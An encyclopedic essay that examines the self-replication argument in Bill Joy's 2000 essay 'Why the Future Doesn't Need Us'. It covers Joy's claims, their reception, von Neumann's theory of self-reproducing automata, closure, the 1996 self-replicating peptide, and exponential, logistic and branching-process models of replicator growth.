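# Self-replication as the special danger in Bill Joy's "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us"

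## The essay and where self-replication appears in it

Bill Joy's *Why the future doesn't need us* is an essay on the dangers of new technology that Wired magazine published in April 2000. Joy, an American computer scientist, argued that genetic engineering, nanotechnology (building things at the scale of atoms and molecules) and robotics could cause human extinction. He said they threaten humanity in a way that earlier dangerous technologies did not, because the products of all three can copy themselves. This ability is usually called self-replication, in which a thing causes another like itself to be made, and the copy can do the same. Any organism, machine or program that does this is a replicator.

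Joy was then chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, a computer company he had helped found. As a graduate student at Berkeley, he had developed the university's version of the Unix operating system and written the text editor vi. At Sun he worked on microprocessors and the Java programming language, and he had recently co-chaired a presidential commission on the future of information technology research. In the essay he describes himself as more a computer architect than a scientist. He relied on books and conversations with friends for his knowledge of biology and nanotechnology.

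### How Joy came to write it

Joy dates his unease to a conversation in a hotel bar in the autumn of 1998, after he and the inventor Ray Kurzweil had both spoken at a technology conference. Joy was sitting with the philosopher John Searle when Kurzweil came over and resumed an argument with Searle from a panel Joy had missed. Kurzweil held that technical progress would accelerate until people became robots or fused with them, and Searle replied that robots could not be conscious. Until then Joy had thought of sentient robots as science fiction. Kurzweil gave him part of the preprint of *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, in which Kurzweil looks forward to near-immortality through union with machines. Joy finished it convinced that Kurzweil had understated the dangers.

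A long quotation in the preprint troubled Joy most. It described people drifting into dependence on machines, and its author turned out to be Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber. Joy also quoted the roboticist Hans Moravec, who expected robots to displace human beings through economic competition. Neither quotation mentions self-replicating machines.

Joy's worry about self-replication came largely from Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation*, which he had read in the mid-1980s. Drexler popularized the idea of the assembler, a hypothetical molecular machine that builds things, possibly including more assemblers, by placing molecules one at a time. Joy enjoyed the book, but physicists then persuaded him that nanotechnology might not work, or at least not soon, and he turned to other things. In the summer of 1999 the physicist Brosl Hasslacher told him that molecular electronics, in which single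 molecules serve as circuit elements, had become practical. Joy reread the book after more than ten years and was dismayed at how little he remembered of its long section on dangers.

Hasslacher's news about electronics led Joy to see two of his three technologies as realistic prospects rather than fiction. Assemblers now seemed likely to him within twenty years. He also changed his forecast for computing. He had expected the exponential improvement of chips to reach physical limits around 2010, but now expected it to continue for another thirty years, producing machines a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000. He thought that would be enough for the robots Kurzweil and Moravec described.

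### The terms

Joy contrasts genetics, nanotechnology and robotics (GNR) with the nuclear, biological and chemical (NBC) weapons of the twentieth century. Nuclear weapons required rare materials and closely guarded information, and biological and chemical weapons tended to require large programs. Governments ran most of this work in military laboratories. Joy argues that GNR technologies need neither large facilities nor rare materials, and that companies are developing them for profit, which makes dangerous work hard to distinguish from legitimate business.

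Joy derives the idea of knowledge-enabled mass destruction (KMD) from this contrast. KMD requires only knowledge, so a small group or a single person could cause it. The definition does not involve copying, so a recipe for making a very large explosion from household goods would qualify.

Joy's remedy is relinquishment, in which people stop developing the technologies they judge too dangerous and limit the search for the knowledge behind them. His chief precedent is the United States' unilateral decision to give up biological weapons. This precedent fits his labels a little awkwardly, because self-replication does not separate the old weapons from the new as cleanly as the labels suggest. He counts state germ-warfare programs under NBC and a plague engineered by one person under GNR, but the germs in both cases may be replicators.

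### The passages on replication, in order

Self-replication first comes up about a sixth of the way through the essay, when Joy asks why he and others had not worried sooner. He answers that people had failed to see how the new technologies differ from the old. Robots, engineered organisms and "nanobots" can self-replicate, which he calls a "dangerous amplifying factor." A bomb goes off once, he writes, but "one bot can become many, and quickly get out of control." These are two separate claims, and Joy treats the second, about control, as though it followed from the first, about number. He also describes the ability in the present tense for all three technologies, although in 2000 only the organisms had it.

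In the next paragraph, Joy discusses computer networks, where passing messages gives programs the chance to replicate out of control. He had worked on networks for much of twenty-five years, and he concedes that such replication is a nuisance that at worst disables a machine or takes down a network. He considers the newer replicators worse because they risk "substantial damage in the physical world." By this reasoning, replication is dangerous only because it multiplies the harm one copy can do, and Joy took the harm from one copy of a computer virus to be small.

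A few lines later Joy introduces knowledge-enabled mass destruction (KMD) and adds that self-replication "hugely" amplifies its destructiveness. This is where he first connects the two halves of his case, about who has the knowledge to start a disaster and how far replication would spread it. He makes the connection in a subordinate phrase, then moves on to the empowerment of "extreme individuals", which follows from the point about knowledge alone.

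Several pages of autobiography come next, ending with the forecast about computing power and the remark that replicating and evolving processes, until now confined to nature, are about to become fields of human activity. The earlier passages described copies multiplying, and this remark adds the possibility that the copies change as they evolve.

Joy returns to the idea immediately in his discussion of robots. He thinks an intelligent robot is possible by 2030, and that from there it is "only a small step to a robot species", meaning a robot that can make evolved copies of itself. He doesn't explain why the step would be small. To copy itself, a robot would need to obtain metals, chips, motors and power as well as be intelligent.

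Oddly, Joy does not mention replication in the pages on genetic engineering. He says his main concern there is the narrow one that someone will create a "White Plague", by accident or design. The name comes from a Frank Herbert novel in which a grieving molecular biologist releases a contagious and selective disease. A contagious disease spreads by replicating, but Joy does not make that connection explicit.

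The longest passage is about nanotechnology, and most of it quotes Drexler on gray goo, the scenario in which runaway molecular replicators consume the living world. Joy adds only a couple of sentences, calling this a depressing end to the human adventure and saying that a simple laboratory accident could cause it. The accident matters because the KMD passage emphasized "extreme individuals," whereas gray goo could happen without anyone intending harm.

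Joy then writes that "most of all the power of destructive self-replication" in genetics, nanotechnology, and robotics (GNR) should give people pause. He supports this claim one technology at a time, but unevenly. For genetic engineering he cites existing practice, which uses the machinery of the cell to replicate its designs. For nanotechnology he cites a scenario, gray goo, in which replication is the danger. For robotics he cites science fiction about machines that run amok, such as the Borg of *Star Trek*.

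In the same paragraph, Joy makes his most far-reaching suggestion, that replication may be more fundamental than people had thought and "hence harder - or even impossible - to control." His evidence is a 1996 article in Nature by the biologist Stuart Kauffman, on the discovery that a peptide (a short chain of amino acids, here 32 of them) can catalyze its own synthesis. Kauffman took this as a hint that self-reproducing molecular systems could rest on a much wider chemical basis than the base-pairing of DNA. That would mean more kinds of things might copy themselves, but the peptide is not evidence that any of them would be hard to stop. An early and otherwise respectful review in The Register, *Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us*, called the distance from peptides to the replication of machines a "quantum leap".

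Joy next mentions replicators when he reports that some serious people propose escaping Earth with von Neumann probes, spacecraft that would travel from star to star and replicate as they went. This is the only place in the essay where he considers replication as something people might want for their own survival. He asks who would answer for the people left behind and whether humanity's troubles would follow it to the stars, but he does not object that the probes could get out of control.

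Joy then considers Drexler's proposed defense against dangerous replicators, an active shield that would work as a kind of immune system for the biosphere. He answers that the shield could itself attack the biosphere, as an immune system can attack the body, and he extends the doubt to shields against engineered organisms and robots. The replication argument bears most directly on relinquishment here, because if nobody can call replicators back and no defense is safe, the only remaining option is not to build them.

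The last passage concerns warning time. The final step of the Manhattan Project, testing a bomb, was large and hard, and those involved could see it coming. Joy thinks a breakthrough to "wild self-replication" in robotics, genetic engineering or nanotechnology could come suddenly, as the cloning of a mammal did. Shortly before this, he remarks that ideas, unlike uranium, can be freely copied and cannot be withdrawn. That remark is about people copying knowledge, so it belongs with knowledge-enabled mass destruction (KMD).

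Joy offers very little argument about self-replication, which he names as his chief reason for concern. The passages on it total some 700 words, in an essay of roughly 12,000 with its notes. He gives more room to the history of the atomic bomb, and a good deal to his own life and the ethics of happiness. He does not say how fast a replicator would have to multiply, what it would feed on or what might slow it down. The only figure he gives is Drexler's, that tough artificial bacteria could reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days.

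### First reception

Joel Garreau reported on the essay in The Washington Post on 12 March 2000, before the magazine was on sale, in an article that Atlee (2000) reprinted in *Are we awake yet?* Joy told Garreau that he meant to evoke Albert Einstein's 1939 letter alerting President Roosevelt to the possibility of an atomic bomb. In the same interview, he explained more fully than he does anywhere in the essay why self-replication makes control so difficult. He said that something that makes more copies of itself is very difficult to recall, and compared the task to eradicating all mosquitoes, which are everywhere, make more of themselves, and mutate and become immune when attacked. The essay mentions resistant mosquitoes only as an example of unintended consequences, some pages before Joy raises replication.

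Markoff (2000), writing in *The New York Times*, placed the ability to self-replicate at the heart of Joy's warning, and Reuters described it as the one characteristic that all three technologies share and that the atomic bomb lacked. Joy himself was part of the news because he was a leading figure in the computer industry, while such warnings, as Markoff observed, had usually come from social critics or from scientists outside the mainstream. Between 13 and 17 March he appeared on NPR, CNN, *Good Morning America* and several other programs, according to *Sun Rises Over Aspen's Bill Joy*.

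Joy's own industry was less receptive. Nathan Myhrvold, on leave as chief technology officer of Microsoft, told Markoff that people had always made apocalyptic predictions about technology, most commonly by claiming that the next generation of it was really different. Myhrvold was questioning whether the danger was new, but he did not discuss replication, which was Joy's reason for saying it was. At an industry conference in Arizona, Reuters found one executive who thought Joy "right on the mark" about technologists' neglect of long-range effects and another who complained that research was moving too slowly. Scott McNealy, the chief executive of Sun, wrote to Wired that, given Joy's track record, people should perhaps spend more time on the issues. Joy told Chaudhry (2000), in *Valley to Bill Joy*, that he had seen no broad outpouring of concern within the industry, and that ordinary people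 seemed better able to get the point.

The first long public argument took place at Stanford University on 1 April 2000, at a symposium organized by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter and titled "Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?" Engelbart's *Hofstadter's Saturday, April 1st, Special* (2000) passed on the announcement, which lists Kurzweil, Moravec, Joy and John Holland, the inventor of genetic algorithms, as main speakers, and the nanotechnology researcher Ralph Merkle among the panelists. An eyewitness report, the Ceptual Institute's *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?* (2000), puts the crowd at 700 to 800.

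According to Craig Kaplan's notes in the Ceptual Institute's *Robo-Souls ... more* (2000), Hofstadter opened by distinguishing two ways the planet could be destroyed. In the "High IQ" route, intelligent machines take over, and in the "Low IQ" route, mindless nanotechnology replicates until everything is gray goo. Joy covered both and added engineered pathogens. As in the essay, he stressed that all three depend more on knowledge than on expensive materials.

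Moravec turned Joy's point against him, saying that the chance of stopping these technologies is "essentially zero" precisely because they need no special materials and work on a small scale. According to the transcript *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100* on organism.earth, he also said that dynamite already reproduces itself in a sense, since people pass on the knowledge of how to make it, and that society has developed ways to cope, much as organisms developed immune systems. The comparison works against Joy's concern about knowledge-enabled mass destruction (KMD) but is weaker against his concern about self-replication, because a stick of dynamite explodes only once and doesn't produce more sticks.

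Merkle and Joy sat side by side and argued several times during the afternoon. Merkle said that relinquishment would leave people ignorant of the real risks, hand the technology to bad actors and prevent it from saving the lives it might save. He wanted research on whether nanotechnology favors attack or defense before anyone acted. According to Slashdot's *Summary Of Symposium On Spiritual Machines*, Joy asked him whether biological weapons favor attack or defense, and Merkle said he was not sure. The Ceptual Institute report has Joy asking about nanotechnology instead. Kurzweil read out a mock press release in which Joy gave up all work on software and hardware, and the audience laughed. Near the end, Kurzweil conceded that pursuing every line of research at full speed was probably naive.

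Joy also asked the audience whether nanotechnology favors offense or defense. One attendee recalled on Slashdot that about half the hall raised their hands for offense and about a third for defense. Merkle then asked who thought the matter needed more study, and more than two thirds raised their hands.

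## What self-replication means

Joy's essay doesn't define self-replication. The usual definition has three conditions: the original makes the copy, the copy resembles the original in the respects that matter, and the copy can make further copies. A page on a photocopier fails the first condition because the photocopier makes the copy.

Self-replication means making a copy out of existing matter, not out of nothing. The mathematician John Kemeny observed in 1955 that if reproduction required making something out of nothing, human beings could not reproduce either. Living things, he wrote, make new ones out of the inert matter around them. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) quotes him in a NASA study of whether a factory on the Moon could build more factories.

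The amount of order already in that matter varies enormously. Freitas and Gilbreath imagine a row of industrial robots, each complete except for one fuse. The first robot takes a fuse from a conveyor belt and plugs it into its neighbor, which starts up and can do the same for the next. This meets all three conditions, yet almost all the assembly was done before the first robot moved. At the other extreme, they imagine a machine that could build a copy of itself from a hot gas of mixed atoms. People fall somewhere in between. Specifying a random heap of atoms with the mass of a large human body would take about 10²⁸ bits, but the human genome holds only about 10¹⁰, and the order already present in our environment supplies the rest. Freitas and Gilbreath conclude that replication is a matter of degree. Joy calls robots, organisms and nanobots alike "self-replicating", but the term doesn't indicate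 how much each can do for itself.

### Von Neumann's scheme

The exact theory of self-replication comes from the mathematician John von Neumann, who lectured on it in Illinois in December 1949. After his death, Arthur Burks edited the lectures and an unfinished manuscript into *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966). Joy names von Neumann once, in the phrase "von Neumann probes", and does not use the theory.

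Von Neumann wanted to show that machines could build machines as complicated as themselves, and eventually more complicated ones, as organisms have done through reproduction and evolution. This was a puzzle because a machine tool is more complicated than the things it makes. Any machine that builds another seems to need a full description of it, plus rules for the building, so each generation should be simpler than the last.

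He pictured a machine floating among an unlimited supply of about a dozen kinds of simple parts, such as girders, switches, "muscles" that contract, and devices that weld and cut. If the parts were as complex as whole organisms, he said, the problem would disappear by definition, as it does with the fuse robots. If they were single atoms, it would become a question of physics.

The machine has three working units and a coded description:

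- The constructor, A, reads a description of any machine X, written φ(X), and builds X from the floating parts. It uses up the description as it goes.
- The copier, B, turns one description into two, whatever the description is of.
- The controller, C, switches A and B on in turn, ties their products together and cuts them loose.
- The description is a chain of girders, on which a side piece stands for 1 and a gap for 0, like holes in a punched tape.

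If the tape describes the machine's own three units, φ(A + B + C), the machine can reproduce itself. The controller starts the copier, which makes two copies of the tape. It then starts the constructor, which follows the instructions on one copy to build a new A + B + C, destroying that copy in the process. The controller attaches the second copy to the new machine and releases the machine. The original machine and its tape, (A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C), have now produced another machine with the same units and the same tape.

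Burks added that when the copier makes only two copies of the tape, the parent gives away its last one and cannot reproduce again, so there is only ever one complete replicator. If the copier makes three copies, the parent keeps one, and one machine becomes two. In this design, replication leads to multiplication only with that small change, which bears on Joy's image of one bot becoming many.

People had long objected that such a machine was impossible. It would need a description of itself, the description would be part of the machine, and so the description would have to contain a description of itself, and so on without end. Von Neumann's tape escapes this because it describes only A, B and C. It does not describe the tape, and it doesn't have to, because the copier duplicates the tape as it stands, much as a clerk can copy out a letter in a language he cannot read. The machine uses the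 same tape once as instructions and once as plain data. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, call this double use the key to avoiding the paradox. (Merkle is the nanotechnology researcher who argued with Joy at Stanford.)

Von Neumann also answered a worry that the argument was circular. He had defined A, B and C to work for any X, and only afterwards chose A + B + C as the X, so the controller's definition does not refer to the particular machine it will help to build.

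A stored description is enough for replication, but later theorists showed that a machine could replicate without one. Freitas and Gilbreath describe a 1976 scheme by Richard Laing in which the machine first builds a small analyzer. The analyzer crawls over the machine and reports the type and position of every part, which provides the missing description.

Cells turned out to work much as von Neumann's machine does. Freitas and Merkle relate a comparison in which ribosomes are the constructor, the enzyme DNA polymerase is the copier, molecules that switch genes on and off are the controller, and DNA is the tape. The match is loose, since cells contain much more, but it holds on a point von Neumann stressed, that the units can reproduce only in combination. Kauffman (1996), in the commentary that Joy cites, likewise observes that virtually no molecule in a living cell, DNA included, catalyzes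 its own formation.

### How copies can change

To show how such machines might evolve, von Neumann added a fourth unit, D, which can be any device. The tape now describes A + B + C + D, and each new machine includes a D. He then asked what a random change to one part would do.

A change to a working unit will usually stop the machine from reproducing itself properly. A damaged controller, for instance, may start the copier at the wrong moment. If the change is on the tape, the parent keeps working but its offspring differs. If it is in the description of A, B or C, the offspring will normally be sterile. If it is in the description of D, the offspring will have a modified device, D′, and a tape that describes D′, so all its descendants will inherit the change. Von Neumann remarked that a random mutation is most probably lethal, as in nature, but may be harmless and heritable.

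Von Neumann suggested making heritable mutation part of the definition of self-reproduction. A growing crystal reproduces itself "by any naive definition," he said, yet nobody wants to call it self-reproducing, and this requirement excludes it. His standard is stricter than Joy's usage. Joy groups "replicating and evolving processes" together, but it is useful to distinguish replication from evolution, because a machine may copy itself faithfully and never evolve, or vary only in ways that kill the line. Von Neumann left open whether a line of machines could become more efficient, partly because he had no satisfactory definition of efficiency.

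### What the theory proves

Von Neumann's floating machine was only a sketch. To make the idea rigorous, he followed a suggestion from the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam and moved the problem to an endless grid of squares. Each square is in one of 29 states, and a fixed rule updates it based on its current state and those of its four neighbors. On this grid he designed a constructor that extends an arm into blank squares and sets them, one by one, to match the pattern described on its tape.

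Von Neumann showed that machines can, in principle, reproduce without paradox and make offspring as complex as themselves. He wrote that he was establishing "certain existence theorems" and could not show that his designs were the best possible or that his assumptions were the fewest.

Von Neumann's proof doesn't establish much of what Joy's argument needs. Time on the grid passes in abstract ticks, so the proof doesn't show how fast a physical replicator would work. Von Neumann left fuel out of the floating model, though he thought he might add a battery later. According to Freitas and Gilbreath, stray signals easily upset the grid machine, and it has no general way to inspect the squares ahead of it, so it relies on the space for its offspring being empty. Von Neumann planned another model that would allow for random failures, but left no finished work on it. The machines he did describe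 reproduce only in an empty world with free parts and no faults, which is far from the conditions in a field or an ocean.

In Joy's favor, however, a replicator that builds only itself could be much simpler than von Neumann's constructor, which can build any machine that its parts allow. Freitas and Merkle quote Barry McMullin's remark that this ability is "absurdly overkill" if the aim is only self-replication. The size and difficulty of von Neumann's design therefore don't show how hard a dangerous replicator would be to make.

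### Closure

The assumption of free parts hides the engineering problem of closure. Closure is the share of its parts, materials, energy and information that a replicator can supply without outside help. Freitas and Merkle ask whether a system can handle matter in every way needed to build itself, get enough energy in the right forms, and direct the whole process. Even a factory that can make every kind of part it needs may not make enough of them, or make them quickly enough.

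Engineers close the gaps one at a time, but each repair tends to open new ones. If the factory cannot make ball bearings, they add a machine that can, and then the factory must be able to make that machine too. Studies of manufacturing in space estimated that 90 to 96 percent closure was attainable in particular cases, though for factories that did not need to replicate. The rest would come from Earth as "vitamin parts", named by analogy with vitamin C, which people must eat but most other vertebrates can make. Microchips are the usual example, because it takes many tons of equipment to make a few ounces of them. Ellery's 2015 conference paper, *Are self replicating machines feasible*, treats near-total closure as the most critical issue for any self-replicating machine, which would have to make its own tools as well as its own parts.

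A system with full closure still takes in materials and energy, but it can exploit nearby sources of them unaided. Closure therefore depends on the system's surroundings. A bacteriophage, a virus that infects bacteria, injects little more than its DNA and uses the bacterium's machinery to build new viruses, so it has everything it needs among bacteria but cannot copy itself in clean water.

This complicates any link between closure and danger, because whether people control the parts a replicator lacks matters more than how many it lacks. A robot that needs microchips from a factory stops multiplying when people stop the deliveries. A virus that needs human cells depends on outside machinery far more than the robot does, but nobody can cut off its supply.

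### Processes that resemble replication

In self-assembly, parts come together on their own to form an ordered whole. Soap molecules in water, for example, collect into tiny spheres. A finished sphere can be entirely regular without playing any part in making the next one.

Growth makes a thing larger without producing a second one. If a factory doubles its floor space and output, its owners still have only one factory to shut down. The distinction between growth and replication is less clear when something breaks up after growing and the pieces keep growing, as crystals do.

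Autocatalysis, in which a product speeds its own formation, overlaps with replication but is not the same thing. Paul and Joyce (2004), in *Minimal self-replicating systems*, describe a reaction that is autocatalytic but does not involve replication. Molecular containers hold a reagent. When a little escapes, it makes two other molecules react, and the products fit the containers better than the reagent does. They displace more of the reagent, which speeds up the reaction. The products thus speed their own formation, but no product molecule serves as a template for another.

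People also copy designs. Moravec said at Stanford that dynamite reproduces itself because people pass on the recipe, but this conflates copying a design with replication. A recipe and a virus both depend on something else to copy them. But a chemist who makes dynamite can be persuaded, licensed or arrested, whereas a cell will carry out whatever genetic instructions it can read, including a virus's instructions to make viruses until the cell bursts.

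Finally, self-improvement changes what a thing can do, but it need not create more copies. A program could rewrite itself to be smarter and remain a single program. Replication doesn't require improvement either, since a weed can spread all summer without gaining any new abilities. Joy's "robot species", with its evolved copies, requires both self-improvement and self-replication.

### Joy's own examples

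Only some of Joy's network messages are replicators. An ordinary message that a network passes along is a design that other machines copy, like the page on the photocopier. A computer worm is a replicator because it carries instructions that cause each machine it reaches to send out more worms. Freitas and Merkle cite such programs as proof that an artificial replicator can have complete information closure. But a worm builds no hardware. It rearranges the states of computers that people have already built and plugged in, much as von Neumann's grid machine rearranges squares that are already there. Sipper (2005), in *Book Review*, divides the field in the same way, into replication as information and physical machines that copy themselves. Joy moves from his experience of the first to fears about the second, which would also require matter and energy closure.

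The Borg of *Star Trek* multiply mainly by capturing people and fitting them with machinery. Each captive becomes a Borg who can capture others. This is replication with whole human beings as the parts, so it is closer to what the fuse robots do than to a machine that lives on rock and sunlight. Joy describes such creatures as "replicating or mutating to escape" the ethical constraints their makers imposed. Mutation in von Neumann's sense has no purpose and is usually fatal. A robot that altered itself to escape a rule would be doing something closer to self-improvement, and it could do so without copying itself.

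Von Neumann probes, spacecraft that reach another star and build more spacecraft there, are the most demanding of the four. They need almost perfect closure because they must find their own ore, energy and instructions light-years from any supplier. They are the essay's clearest example of a true replicator and the furthest from anything that existed in 2000. Even a perfect probe could not multiply without limit, because its descendants could spread no faster than they could travel, as Freitas and Merkle point out.

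In a note to the passage on gray goo, Joy mentions ice-nine, from Kurt Vonnegut's 1963 novel *Cat's Cradle*. Ice-nine is a form of ice that stays solid at ordinary temperatures, and in the novel it escapes and freezes the oceans. Joy calls this "a gray-goo-like accident". A crystal of ice-nine grows by making the water it touches freeze in the same pattern, and any splinter can start the process again elsewhere. This barely counts as replication on the plain definition, and it does not meet von Neumann's stricter one because the crystal cannot vary and pass the variation on.

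Ice-nine is nevertheless as deadly as anything else Joy mentions, which is a problem for his claim that replication sets the new technologies apart. He describes a similar case in his history of the atomic bomb. Before the first test, a calculation by Edward Teller made physicists worry that the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere, until a revised calculation put the chance at three in a million. Such a fire would have spread across the world without any replicator, and it would have come from a nuclear weapon. A process can spread out of control if it makes more of whatever drives it and its surroundings are full of what it consumes. Replicators are one example. The more elaborate ones can also undergo heritable change, which ice and fire cannot.

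### The peptide

Joy's only scientific evidence that replication may be impossible to control is a peptide 32 amino acids long. David Lee and colleagues reported it in *Nature* in August 1996, in the same issue as Kauffman's commentary. They had modeled the peptide on part of a yeast protein whose helical chains coil around one another, and reasoned that one helix might hold shorter pieces of its partner in place while the pieces joined.

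The experiment supplied those pieces ready-made, as one fragment of 15 amino acids and another of 17. Paul and Joyce explain that in such systems the full-length molecule, or template, binds both fragments so that their reactive ends lie side by side. The ends join to make a second full-length molecule, and the two molecules must separate before either can act as a template for another copy. A chain of 32 amino acids has 31 links, and the template helps form only one of them. Chemists had already made the other 30 and prepared the ends to react.

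Lee's group tested for self-copying by adding different amounts of finished peptide to a fixed supply of fragments. Production was faster when they started with more peptide, so the peptide was speeding up its own formation. Kauffman reports that unwanted by-products made up less than 15 percent of the yield. According to Paul and Joyce, the reaction runs about 500 times as fast when the finished peptide is there to act as a template.

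But the peptide's growth was slower than exponential. In exponential growth, four times as many replicators produce copies four times as fast. The peptide's rate rose only with the square root of the amount present, so four times as much template merely doubled it. Template and copy bind so tightly that they stay together, and neither can make anything while bound. As the peptide accumulates, more of it is bound, so each doubling takes longer than the last even if the fragments never run out. In the experiment they would run out, and Kauffman notes that the system, left alone, runs to equilibrium and stops.

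Kauffman was excited by the result but unsure of its importance. He wrote that it might prove "either a mere chemical curiosity, or seminal." He asked whether the peptide was a rare chemical quirk or a route to self-reproducing systems on a wider basis than DNA's base-pairing, and answered that "we cannot know" at this stage. Joy quotes only the second half of that question. He does say that nobody knows how widespread the ability is, but he leaves out the possibility that it is a quirk and adds the inference about control, which Kauffman does not make.

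If self-copying molecules turned out to be common, relinquishment would be harder, because a ban on work with DNA would not keep people from discovering replicators based on other chemistries. Stopping a particular replicator once it is loose is a separate problem that depends on how fast it spreads, what it feeds on and what destroys it. Even a very basic chemical process can be stopped, as people do with combustion when they put out fires. The peptide is about as easy to control as a replicator could be, since it stops copying itself when someone stops adding fragments that do not occur outside the laboratory.

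Later work made such molecules much better at copying. By 2002 chemists had shortened the peptide chain to 26 amino acids so that template and copy would separate more easily. This brought growth close to exponential, and the template made the reaction 100,000 times faster. In the same year Paul and Joyce, in *A self-replicating ligase ribozyme*, described an RNA molecule whose rate of copying rose in proportion to its amount, although its ingredients tended to stick to one another, which limited its copying. All these molecules still joined pieces that chemists had made for them. Keeping replication going was difficult throughout, and Paul and Joyce note in their review that a design tuned well enough to work is often "intolerant of change".

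## The argument from copying to loss of control

Joy leaves his readers to assemble the argument from remarks spread across the whole essay. Put in order, with the missing steps filled in, it has five premises and a conclusion:

1. The products of genetics, nanotechnology and robotics (GNR) can replicate. Joy states this outright.
2. They can replicate in the open, without human help. Joy never states this, though he assumes it when he writes of "wild self-replication" and when he quotes Drexler on artificial bacteria that spread like pollen.
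3. The total harm therefore does not depend on the amount released. Joy implies this by contrasting a bomb, which explodes once, with a bot that becomes many.
4. The replicators multiply faster than people can respond. Joy says that a bot can "quickly" get out of control, but he does not compare its speed with the speed of any response.
5. No defense will work in time. Joy states this, and adds that the side effects of developing a shield would be at least as dangerous as the threat.
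6. So one accident or one malicious person can cause unlimited harm. Joy mentions the accident when he discusses gray goo and the malicious person when he introduces knowledge-enabled mass destruction (KMD).

The argument also assumes that each copy does some harm.

Joy's conclusion is about what could happen, so he needs to show only that one GNR product would behave this way, provided that somebody builds it. The argument is therefore hard to refute by pointing to feeble replicators. But even if it is sound, it counts only against products that fit its premises, and Joy applies it to three whole fields.

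Drexler's version of the argument was more guarded. In the passage Joy quotes, Drexler wrote that dangerous replicators could easily spread too fast to stop, "at least if we make no preparation." Without the premise that no defense will work in time, Joy's argument would support only Drexler's conclusion that people should prepare.

### How fast copies multiply

If nothing holds replicators back, their number after a time t is

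N(t) = N₀ · 2^(t/T)

where N₀ is the number released and T is the time they take to double. If they double every hour, a single replicator becomes about 17 million in a day.

The formula shows why the amount released matters little. It takes about 40 doublings to get from one replicator to a trillion. Releasing a thousand skips only the first ten, so with a doubling time of one hour the trillion arrives ten hours sooner. A thousand bombs, by contrast, do something like a thousand times the damage of one. A warning may also come late, because after 30 of the 40 doublings the replicators have reached only a thousandth of their final number.

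People have misused this formula before. In *Don't Count Society Out*, a reply to Joy, Brown and Duguid (2001) compare his fear to the economist Thomas Malthus's argument in the 1790s that population would outgrow the food supply. Malthus's figures implied that population would double every 25 years and be 256 times larger by 2000, while food production would grow only ninefold. The population actually grew about sixfold, and food production kept up. Farming became far more productive, and people who moved to cities wanted smaller families. Malthus had treated the doubling time as fixed, but it depended on how people lived.

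Replicators in general can keep doubling only under demanding conditions. Freitas and Merkle list four: plentiful materials, energy and information; somewhere for waste to go; room to move; and few enough deaths, whether from breakdown, predators or anything else. When food or space runs short, biologists often describe the result with the logistic equation:

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

Here r is the growth rate without limits (ln 2 divided by T), and K is the largest number the environment can support. While N is small, the bracket is close to 1 and the population doubles about every T. When N reaches half of K, each replicator multiplies at half its original rate, and growth stops when N reaches K.

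Crowding can slow growth long before food runs out everywhere. Freitas and Merkle describe square factories that spread across a flat surface by building copies next to themselves. The number doubles for four generations, but by then the factories in the middle are surrounded, and only those at the edge can build more. In one such layout, the total after n generations is from then on 2n² − 6n + 8. That gives 688 factories after 20 generations, compared with about a million if doubling had continued. Starting at many scattered sites postpones the slowdown, so replicators that blew about like pollen would largely avoid it.

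These limits are a reason to doubt the word "unlimited" in the conclusion, but they offer little comfort, because a replicator that could eat any living thing would have a very high K. Brown and Duguid add that a chain reaction can last only within a narrow range of strength, since it dies out if it is too weak and destroys what it feeds on if it is too strong. They say a new virus that is too efficient will kill the host it needs to reproduce. That is a good reason to expect long-lived replicators to be fairly mild, but a replicator too efficient to last could still kill its first hosts.

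### Whether a line of replicators survives

The doubling formula assumes growth, which requires the reproduction number, R, to be above 1. R is the average number of working copies that each replicator leaves in a given environment. If a machine copies itself once an hour but lasts only 50 minutes outdoors on average, R is about 0.83 and each generation is smaller than the one before. If each replicator makes b copies an hour and breaks down at an average rate of m per hour, R is b/m. Freitas and Merkle write the same condition for growth as b − m > 0.

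When R is below 1, each escaped replicator leads to an average of 1/(1 − R) replicators in all, counting itself. At R = 0.9, that is ten, so a million escaped replicators would lead to about ten million in all before dying out. Replication would make the accident ten times worse, but the harm would still be proportional to the amount released, as it is with bombs. The third premise is therefore false for any replicator whose R stays below 1.

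When R is above 1, a line of replicators may still die out by chance, because the first few may all break down before making any copies. The mathematics of this problem began in 1873, when Francis Galton asked how often a surname would disappear if each man had a random number of sons. Henry Watson's solution was partly wrong, because it implied that every surname eventually dies out.

The correct solution starts from the fact that a replicator's line dies out only if the lines of all its copies die out. If q is the chance that a line dies out, the chance that all the copies' lines die out is q² for two copies and q³ for three. *Sensitivity analysis of epidemic forecasting and spreading on networks* sets out this method for epidemics.

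 Weighting each case by its probability p₀, p₁, p₂ and so on gives

q = p₀ + p₁q + p₂q² + p₃q³ + …

If copies arise independently at a steady average rate, their number follows the Poisson distribution, and the equation becomes

q = e^(−R(1 − q))

One solution is always q = 1, which means certain extinction. When R is 1 or less, it is the only solution from 0 to 1. When R is above 1, there is also a smaller solution, which is the actual chance of extinction.

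| R | Chance that one line dies out | Chance that ten independent lines all die out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 or less | 1 | 1 |
| 1.1 | 0.82 | 0.14 |
| 1.5 | 0.42 | 0.00016 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.0000001 |

At R = 1.5, a single escape has a 0.417 chance of dying out, or about two in five. The chance that ten independent escapes all die out is 0.417^10, or about one in 6,000. Two escapes in a row that died out would be weak evidence of safety, since this would happen about one time in six even at R = 1.5.

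The figures change if some replicators leave many copies and most leave few. Hartfield and Alizon (2013), in *Introducing the Outbreak Threshold in Epidemiology*, use a model in which a number *I* of separate infections all die out with probability (1/R)^*I*. For ten infections at R = 1.5, that is still only about 1.7 percent, though it is a hundred times the Poisson figure. They calculate that an outbreak needs about four times as many cases before it is almost sure to continue when a few people do most of the spreading, as with the respiratory disease SARS.

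All these calculations assume R is known, but for a new replicator it would not be. Suppose the evidence leaves an even chance that R is 0.5 or 1.5. Ten escapes would then all die out about half the time, because R might be 0.5. The argument from copying to loss of control depends on whether R exceeds 1 outdoors, which a high copying rate in a laboratory does not settle.

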